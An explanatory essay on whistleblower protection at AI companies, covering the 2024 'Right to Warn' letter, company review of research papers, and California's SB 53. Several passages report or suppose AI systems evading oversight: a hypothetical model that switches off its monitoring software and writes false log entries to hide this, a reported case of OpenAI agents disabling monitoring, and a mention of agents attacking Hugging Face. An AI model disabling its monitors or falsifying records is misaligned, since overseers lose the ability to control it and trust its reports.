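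The first principle would probably not change much by itself if Barnes is right about what keeps people quiet. She lists confidentiality agreements first, then the informal ways a company can respond to a critic, such as collaborating less eagerly on research, enforcing confidentiality more strictly or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. A company could do all of these without a non-disparagement clause.

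The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. If employees can't verify the anonymity, they have to take the company's word that nobody will trace their reports. OpenAI's integrity hotline was anonymous but internal. The company had also just formed a Safety and Security Committee, but Altman was a member, so it was not an independent judge of his decisions. Even a well-designed channel can't fully hide the source of a report on a test that only five people ran, because the results themselves point to that group.

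Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows why employees might want protection when they take concerns to the board. OpenAI dismissed him from its superalignment team in April 2024. By his account, as thezvi summarises it, he had written a memo warning that the company was badly protected against theft of its model weights and research secrets, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says that HR gave him an official warning for sharing it, and that he was later told the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The stated reason for his dismissal was that he had leaked information in a planning document he shared with outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential parts first.

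This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal. If it is accurate, he lost his job partly for telling the directors about a problem they were responsible for. Anonymity would not have helped him much, since the company presumably knew who had written the memo.

The third principle is a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with the board and regulators, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". This condition is a real concession to the companies, because the signatories are not asking for freedom to publish model weights or training methods. But "appropriately" does not specify what staff must keep secret, and the company would be the first to decide. A company that classed its test results as trade secrets could adopt this principle and still forbid the tester in the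 earlier example to reveal her 8 in 20. The third principle might therefore protect warnings much better than it protects insider evidence.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and criticised the letter, thought that staff were already free to speak about the risks. He wrote that people who cared about the risks had been discussing them in public for years with the support of company leaders, and that only confidential information was off limits. But four of his colleagues were willing to sign the letter only anonymously, so at least some people at OpenAI didn't feel as free as he did.

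### The fourth principle

The most disputed principle is that companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. They say employees should stay free to go to the public until then.

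The principle's last condition puts pressure on companies. The signatories evidently thought no adequate process existed in June 2024, so a company that agreed to the principle would have had to accept public disclosures immediately or quickly build an adequate process. Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, defended the letter along these lines. They wanted a process that people would actually use, and they doubted that companies would create one if they faced no consequences for failing to.

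Achiam said the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement". He warned that even well-meant leaks from leading AI companies could be outright dangerous, and said that a right to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough. "At will" is an exaggeration, because the information must concern risk and employees must try other routes first. But he is right that a great deal depends on the employee's own judgement. Suppose the tester reports her 8 in 20 to the board, the board takes advice, and the company releases the model with an extra filter that she considers useless. It is unclear whether the process has failed or has worked and reached a decision she disagrees with, and the signatories don't say who should decide.

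Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later go public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but it is less relevant to employees who might publish what they hear. If Achiam is right, the fourth principle could give employees more freedom to share evidence while reducing how much of it they see. Neither offered more than personal experience on how large this effect would be.

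thezvi supported the first three principles and thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that anyone would believe a promise not to retaliate, and preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences. But he distinguished between the consequences, and thought it highly reasonable to ask at a minimum that companies not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm. This seems a sensible compromise. A company can hardly go on trusting someone who has published its secrets, but it doesn't need to ruin her. It would still leave public disclosure to people who can afford to lose their jobs.

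The fourth principle has no trade-secret exception like the one in the third, only the general promise to avoid unnecessary release. Whether that promise is enough depends on the evidence. The tester could publish her 8 in 20 without the prompts that produced the answers, so the public would learn of the danger but not how to reproduce it. An unrepaired security hole is much harder to disclose safely, because a description detailed enough for experts to confirm it may also let a thief exploit it.

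### The replies

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", without accepting or rejecting any of the four principles. Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Anthropic had not replied to the Washington Post by the time the newspaper published its report.

Critics outside the companies mostly complained about how little the letter contained. Platformer wrote that people who sign such letters don't connect their general worries to their own companies' products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like. It predicted that readers would see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI safety. That is a fair prediction about a warning without data, but the signatories could hardly include information they were asking for permission to disclose.

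### What insiders made public in 2024

Kokotajlo made one specific claim when the letter came out. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested in India a version of its Bing search engine that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the "deployment safety board", a joint body that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider release once it found out.

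Kokotajlo's account described a specific event and a specific missed step, which made it closer to insider evidence than to a warning, but he had it second-hand. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and readers had no way to tell who was right.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the news outlet Madhyamam, but the claim that it lacked approval still rests on insiders' accounts. Toner told the Senate in September 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the safety board's approval and had reached tens of thousands of users. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. The public first heard of the test more than a year after GPT-4's general release,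 too late to affect the decision to release it.

The best corroborated disclosure of the year concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Three people told the Washington Post anonymously that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the new Preparedness Framework tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began.

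OpenAI let a member of its preparedness team answer, also anonymously, and he confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. He considered that sufficient but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". He also said that the team had rehearsed in advance, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on having human evaluators ready in different cities, and agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

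Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a week but dispute whether that was enough time. Outsiders could judge this only from the test records. Even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. The case resembles the one Hilton had described, in which a company carries out the procedure it promised but gives its staff too little time.

Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned from OpenAI in February, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said OpenAI's public position was that it took security seriously. His testimony was first-hand and under oath, but he supplied no dates or documents. The public can't inspect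 a company's past access controls, though the senators could have asked OpenAI for its records.

Aschenbrenner's account of his memo partly supports Saunders, although they had worked on the same team and may have relied on some of the same knowledge. Saunders also spoke in the past tense and in general terms, so his statements would have been of very little use to a thief. An insider can therefore tell the public about poor security without making the problem much worse, but such general claims are harder to check.

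In his testimony, he also warned that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, that it might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems, and that human-level AI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He said that o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Outside specialists could examine that claim once they had access to the model.

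Toner, a former director, testified at the same hearing. Senator Josh Hawley asked her what she had meant about inaccurate information. Even under oath, she agreed to elaborate only "to the extent that I can without breaching any confidentiality obligations", according to the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024). Her two main examples, the India test and GPT-4o, had both already appeared in the press.

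Hawley then read Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tests extensively and brings in outside experts before any release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but the question was how much is enough, who decides, and what incentives they have. A week of testing for GPT-4o could fit Altman's description, so senators needed to know how long the testing lasted to judge his assurance.

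Two further disclosures concerned the resources given to OpenAI's superalignment team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered it. Aschenbrenner said the same, and Saunders testified that the team's leaders resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Because OpenAI promised a specific share, an auditor with the company's computing records could check fairly easily whether it kept the promise.

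In August, Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained at OpenAI. Kokotajlo described those who left as "sort of individually giving up". People often announce job changes, so outsiders can partly check such a figure, though they might disagree about who counted as safety staff.

Kokotajlo's best-known statements that year were forecasts. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Readers could weigh his reasoning and experience, but he offered no data from inside OpenAI that would let them test either forecast.

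### What companies have adopted since

Companies have made the clearest progress on the first principle, since OpenAI and Anthropic both retreated from non-disparagement clauses in 2024. Those changes left in place the confidentiality agreements that Barnes considered more important.

Companies have partly responded to the second principle. Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, when the letter appeared. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and xAI's promise of anonymous reporting partly serve the same goal. These channels mainly take reports to people inside the company, whereas the signatories also wanted a channel to independent experts.

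It is hard to say whether any company has adopted the third principle. A company can quickly publish a policy against retaliation, but outsiders can only tell whether it tolerates criticism by seeing whether employees who criticise it keep their jobs.

None of these promises covers the fourth principle, so an employee who tried every internal route and then published her test results would have to rely on whatever legal protection she had.

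## Company review of research papers before publication

An employee doesn't need such protection if the company lets her publish her results in a scientific paper, but approval can be hard to get when the results are alarming.

### How review works

University researchers can usually submit a paper to a journal or conference for independent expert review when they think it is ready, but at a company, internal reviewers see it first. Dave and Dastin described Google's process in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), drawing on internal documents and interviews. Google already checked papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. In 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects. None of those teams is responsible for judging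 whether a finding is true, and consulting them could end a project before a paper was written.

Trade secrets and security can be reasonable grounds for holding back a paper, as they are for confidentiality agreements. Governments also restrict some research for security reasons. US law classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and a 1951 act lets the government block publication of patent applications with national security implications. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites both laws in proposing that high-risk AI organisations submit their results to verification authorities before publishing. Unlike such an authority, a company has its own products to protect, and almost any finding of danger in its models is bad publicity.

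Suppose the tester in the earlier example writes a paper about her 8 in 20 result. Her company could hold the paper for six months, by which time the model is on sale. It could ask her to replace the number with a statement that the model "sometimes gave concerning answers", or it could refuse permission to publish. Readers of the published version can't see the draft, and her confidentiality agreement stops her from showing it to them. She may also expect all this and choose another topic.

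A ban on criticising the company deprives the public of a scientist's opinion, but blocking her paper also deprives other scientists of her method: how she prompted the model, how she decided that an answer was usable, and how often she got one. They could have tried the method on models they have access to, found a mistake in it, or designed a better test. A warning alone gives them nothing to build on, even if they believe her. Confidential reports to officials don't give them the method either. Researchers who studied how little some health start-ups publish wrote that sharing data privately with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community", according to Healthcare Dive.

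### Google in 2020

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that said speech-mimicking AI could disadvantage marginalised populations. She says Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation and expedited it. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts under way to address them.

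An ordinary peer reviewer might make the same complaint as Dean. But an author can answer a peer reviewer or take the paper to another journal, whereas Gebru's critic was her employer. The paper came out anyway in March 2021. Two of its four listed authors worked at the University of Washington, so Google did not control whether it appeared. The dispute probably brought it many more readers.

Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, which people often connect with her departure. Three employees told them the policy began in June 2020. It covered dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal webpage, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

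Dave and Dastin describe changes to three papers. The first was about systems that recommend content, like YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The draft had included concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

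In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. A careful reader could still have noticed the problem, because the published paper describes a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

The third paper bears most directly on danger. Its authors had found that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the internet material used to develop it, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The draft explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, the authors removed the discussion of legal risks and Google published the paper. Scientists still learned of the finding, and lawyers could work out its implications themselves. The edit to the recommendation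 paper did more damage, because the final version would have given readers nearly the opposite impression from the draft.

Mitchell said that if Google stopped its experts from publishing for reasons unrelated to high-quality peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the report. Dean had said earlier that month that the company was working to improve its review process and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the past year.

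The evidence for these edits is fairly strong, since Reuters saw a draft, heard internal correspondence and could compare both with what Google published. Nobody can make that comparison for a paper that was never published. The Google cases may therefore understate the effects of review, and they provide very little evidence of how often Google refused a paper outright.

### Google DeepMind and Meta in 2025

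In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. The scientists said the aim was to protect its edge over competitors, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could delay some papers for up to six months and blocked others. Berkowitz, a blogger who summarised the report, adds that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI and that researchers had to convince several people of a paper's merits. One current researcher thought DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like the "transformers" paper today, in which Google researchers introduced in 2017 the design that most language models still use.

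Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, and the Iris.ai chief executive complained mainly that it would slow innovation. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked papers on other companies' vulnerabilities because it did not want to appear "hostile".

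It is unclear how many of these papers concerned danger, since a comparison that makes Gemini look bad might be about mathematics. Withholding papers on rivals' vulnerabilities is more worrying, because competitors are among the few organisations with the skill to find such flaws. A delay can be sensible, since security researchers normally tell the company responsible about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they publish. But refusing a paper to avoid a quarrel leaves the rival's customers uninformed even after a fix is possible.

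DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said that it still shared a lot of research. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023. According to Berkowitz, DeepMind also argued that the new process saved researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish. This benefits researchers, but for outsiders it means that some studies end before producing a result. One unnamed scientist called being unable to publish "a career killer", and for some people it was a direct reason to leave.

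Meta made a similar change the same year. The Information reported that the company's Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, would have to put its papers through an additional review, and that some members regarded this as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. The change bothered Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, so much that he mused to colleagues about resigning as chief scientist. He may have had other reasons too. The Decoder also mentions that Meta appointed a different chief scientist for its superintelligence labs. The dispute seems to have been about scientific freedom in general, and neither report mentions a paper about a danger.

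### OpenAI's economic research

The dispute at OpenAI was about harm to workers. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on WIRED's reporting. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

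CleanTechnica (2025) reports that four people close to the situation told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the negative impact of AI. The company replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Both could be true, because a team can take on more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome results. Hesitation is also harder to prove than refusal. Cunningham's message is good evidence of what he thought, but it doesn't show that OpenAI refused to publish a particular paper.

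A year earlier, in October 2024, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's "AGI Readiness" team, announced that he was leaving and that the company was disbanding the team and moving its economic researchers elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). He expected to have more freedom to do research outside the company. Departures like his and Cunningham's may make later disputes less likely because the people who remain are more willing to accept the limits.

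Outside economists can study job losses without OpenAI's help, since employers and governments keep records of who is working. But they can't see what OpenAI's customers use its products for, and that information might reveal a change before it appeared in employment statistics. Holding back the research would therefore probably delay public understanding of the harm rather than prevent it. Outsiders couldn't make the tester's finding themselves, however, because only her company has access to the unreleased model.

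### What the companies publish about their own failures

AI companies also publish many findings that make their models look dangerous. They usually release a new model with a system card, a long document describing its tests, including some that it failed. Google (2025) says it has produced more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Companies can therefore examine a rival's weaknesses when both agree to it, though DeepMind reportedly blocked similar work for fear of seeming hostile.

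OpenAI listed some of its publications on monitorability in October 2026, while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. The list in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a study called "Monitoring Monitorability", evaluations that anyone can use, and the system card for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The evaluations may matter most for consensus, because outsiders can run them on other models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who called a paper on the subject led by two of the dismissed researchers "extremely influential".

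These publications are strong evidence that companies don't suppress every alarming result, but weaker evidence that they publish the most alarming ones. A company chooses which tests go into its system card, and it can redact outside evaluators' findings, as METR said OpenAI had done. OpenAI published a useful technical report on its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The report therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have published an incident that only OpenAI knew about.

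Companies also tell readers little about how they arrive at their results. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Participants from industry said they rely heavily on internal evaluations, which the companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. Companies often update these tests using records of real use and the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The paper recommends that companies publish at least a high-level description of their methods. Without one, a scientist who reads that a model passed a test may not know how hard the test was.

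### Findings of danger or commercial detail

Most of the evidence is consistent with companies restricting publication generally, for commercial reasons. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with at least one industry author had fallen notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. This decline covers research of all kinds. In June 2026 The Information also referred to leading AI companies' move to share less research, without singling out safety.

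Reviewers seem to treat findings that reflect badly on the company's own products more strictly than other research. The clearest examples are the Google edits of 2020 and the unflattering Gemini results. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a pattern that could have the same cause. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, from five leading companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise once people are using them. A company can look careful if it catches a flaw before release, but it may face lawsuits over harm to existing customers.

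But the companies may have hired more people to work on alignment. Strauss and colleagues could count only published papers, so they could not tell a study that a company blocked from one that nobody attempted. Figures on how many papers each company's reviewers received, delayed and refused, sorted by subject, would do much to settle the question. A company could publish them without revealing any trade secret.

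None of the reports on Google, DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI describes a blocked paper about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that helps people build weapons. This is mildly reassuring, but such a paper would be the hardest for a journalist to learn about, because very few people would have worked on it and the company could defensibly cite security as a reason not to publish it.

A design that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons may also be the source of a danger. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic withholds its model architectures even from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, a paper demonstrating the problem would probably have to describe the design. A reviewer who wanted only to protect the company's most valuable secret, not to hide the danger, would still refuse the paper.

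## California's SB 53 and the other protections already in law

A researcher whose company won't let her publish a finding can still take it to the government. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a California law in force since 1 January 2026 protects some employees who do this even if their company has broken no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it also has a section on whistleblowers.

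### Who can use it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. LawAI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was large. The list has probably grown since, because companies keep using more computing power, but outsiders often don't know how much a company has used.

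The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, harm from a catastrophe, and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

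LawAI thinks this probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. On a broad reading, it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights is a loss of property. On a narrow reading, it could include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is right, and until then an employee may not know whether she can safely report something.

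The Act does not protect contractors or outside evaluators such as METR. LawAI notes that companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Act also does not mention former employees, so it is unclear what protection it offers someone who resigns before reporting.

### What they can report

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

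- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

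The tester in the earlier example, who found that a model gave usable help with a biological weapon in 8 of 20 trials, would probably qualify. Her job is to look for such dangers, and she could reasonably fear more than 50 casualties if the help was at an expert's level.

Many other dangers don't qualify. If criminals direct a model to attack a hospital's computers, the attack is not covered, however many patients die, because humans directed it. Harm that builds up through separate events doesn't qualify either. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that include ChatGPT coaching people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even hundreds of such deaths would not be covered, because they would not arise from a single incident.

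The Act protects covered employees who report a foreseeable danger before anyone is hurt, as long as they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, was therefore wrong to report in December 2025 that the Act mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. Actual injury is part of the definition of most critical safety incidents, which helps determine who counts as a covered employee, but the danger an employee reports only has to be foreseeable. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the outlet that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the requirement, since reasonable cause is enough. But an employee does have to form some view of the number of casualties, which is very hard with a new technology, and the company's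 lawyers can dispute her estimate.

Employees can also report violations of the Act's other rules, and this may prove more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. (Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.)

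Under SB 53, a company that skips its own safety tests may now be breaking the law, where before it was only breaking a promise. This makes California's general whistleblower statute more useful, because that statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law. If OpenAI rushed another model through testing in a week, as it did with GPT-4o, an employee in any department who reasonably believed that this departed from the company's framework could report it. However, each company writes its own framework, and SB 53 sets no particular standard for it, so a company can limit what counts as a violation by promising less.

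### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the Act points to California's, since it requires the Attorney General to report to the state's legislature and governor. It is less clear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", and LawAI shares this doubt. Luskin also describes the Act as protecting employees who warn the public, but the Act does not include the public among the permitted recipients.

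SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to block these reports. A company can no longer use a confidentiality clause like the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit release to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but the Act does not stop the company from enforcing the clause if she goes to a newspaper.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them.

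This gives the "Right to Warn" signatories part of what they wanted, a required route for concerns to reach the board, but not verifiable anonymity. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and the Act doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. Because reports only have to reach directors once a quarter, a company could also receive a report about a model and release the model before showing them the report.

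An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the Act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her fear is sincere but poorly supported and the company identifies her, she may have no claim under the Act even though she used the channel as intended.

### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who loses her job can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes retaliation easier to prove. But the Act might not have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. Child-safety concerns like hers are far from the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would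 probably have been protected only if she had reported a violation of law.

A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The order stays in force if the company appeals. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees.

The financial penalties look weak. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, whereas other violations of SB 53 by a large developer can cost up to $1 million each. A lawsuit might cost the company more, since LawAI says the employee would be entitled to damages. But Luskin notes that the Act doesn't specify compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay, and she expects further litigation over what employees can recover. She adds that the Act permits arbitration agreements, so the company may be able to keep the dispute, and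 any evidence of danger in it, out of open court. Employees in California may do better with an older claim, for dismissals that violate public policy, which she thinks gives them significant rights without the Act's thresholds.

SB 53 has no rule on clawbacks of vested equity. A company that cancelled a covered employee's vested shares because she wrote to the Attorney General would presumably be retaliating, but the law wouldn't protect her if she had spoken to a reporter instead.

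### How the bill became narrower

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have protected contractors and advisers as well as employees, but Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a report. SB 53 was meant to put the experts' recommendations into law, and its early drafts also protected contractors, board members and employees in any role.

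Legislators rewrote dozens of lines of the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, and the final amendment limited whistleblower protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. It also says that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared late the week before. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, still described the bill as protecting "whistleblowers at leading AI labs", and that summary did not mention that most of the labs' staff might not qualify.

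The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, his office said it could not answer, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

Several early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened transparency in an industry that already had little regulation. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard. Those laws have for years protected reports about practices that break no law, a protection Wiener had called a "very bold new step."

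Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, the number who might use them unfairly against companies would go "really high", and that he took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. His concern about unfair use has some merit. Once an employee has made a report, the burden of proof makes it harder for the company to dismiss her for any reason, so someone who expects to be fired has a motive to find something to report. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting the protection to safety staff, because they are likely to make better-informed reports.

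The point about trade secrets is less convincing, since the protected reports go to officials and managers and the Act exempts them from California's public records law. Limiting protection by job is also a crude way to prevent unfair reports. The reasonable cause requirement already leaves baseless reports unprotected, while the job test can deny protection to the only person who noticed a problem, even if their report is well founded.

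### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer at a large developer works on making models cheaper to run. While reading server logs, she finds that in 6 of 300 sessions of ordinary internal work, an unreleased model switched off the software that monitors it and wrote false entries to hide this. She thinks the model could escape the company's control and attack other networks. Such a case is plausible. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

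She tells her manager first. SB 53's protection for reporting a danger probably doesn't apply to her, because managing such risks is not her job. The general statute protects her only if she reasonably believes that the company has broken a law. The model's behaviour may well be a critical safety incident, in which case the company has 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If she learns that the company has known for a month and reported nothing, she has a violation to report. But if she is the first to notice, which is when her warning is most useful, there is no violation yet, and neither statute clearly protects her for telling her own manager. Most managers would presumably be grateful for the warning.

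The same rules apply if she writes to the Attorney General. She may struggle to find out whether the company has reported the incident, because the state keeps those reports out of public records. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody goes to the Attorney General unnecessarily. A colleague on the safety team who had seen the same logs could go to the Attorney General without waiting for a deadline to pass.

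If she gives the logs to a journalist, neither statute protects her. As LawAI notes, SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. The company could dismiss her and enforce her confidentiality agreement. She could perhaps tell the journalist that she is worried about how the company monitors its models, without revealing anything confidential, but SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from dismissing her for that either.

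### Protections elsewhere

The engineer would have more protection in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, New York relies on its existing law to protect AI employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law also covers contractors, and LawAI says that significant harm to a single person can be enough. The engineer would not need to find a violation, estimate the casualties or belong to the safety team. Illinois law also protects reports of danger, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same for AI workers across the country. But New York's broader protection does little for the large share of frontier AI staff who work under California contracts.

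The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects some disclosures to the public, and the EU's AI Office has its own reporting channel. The directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which LawAI thinks would be valuable in the San Francisco Bay Area because spouses often both work in AI. Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger might keep her job, but her husband could still lose his.

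For an employee in California, the main protections already in force are these:

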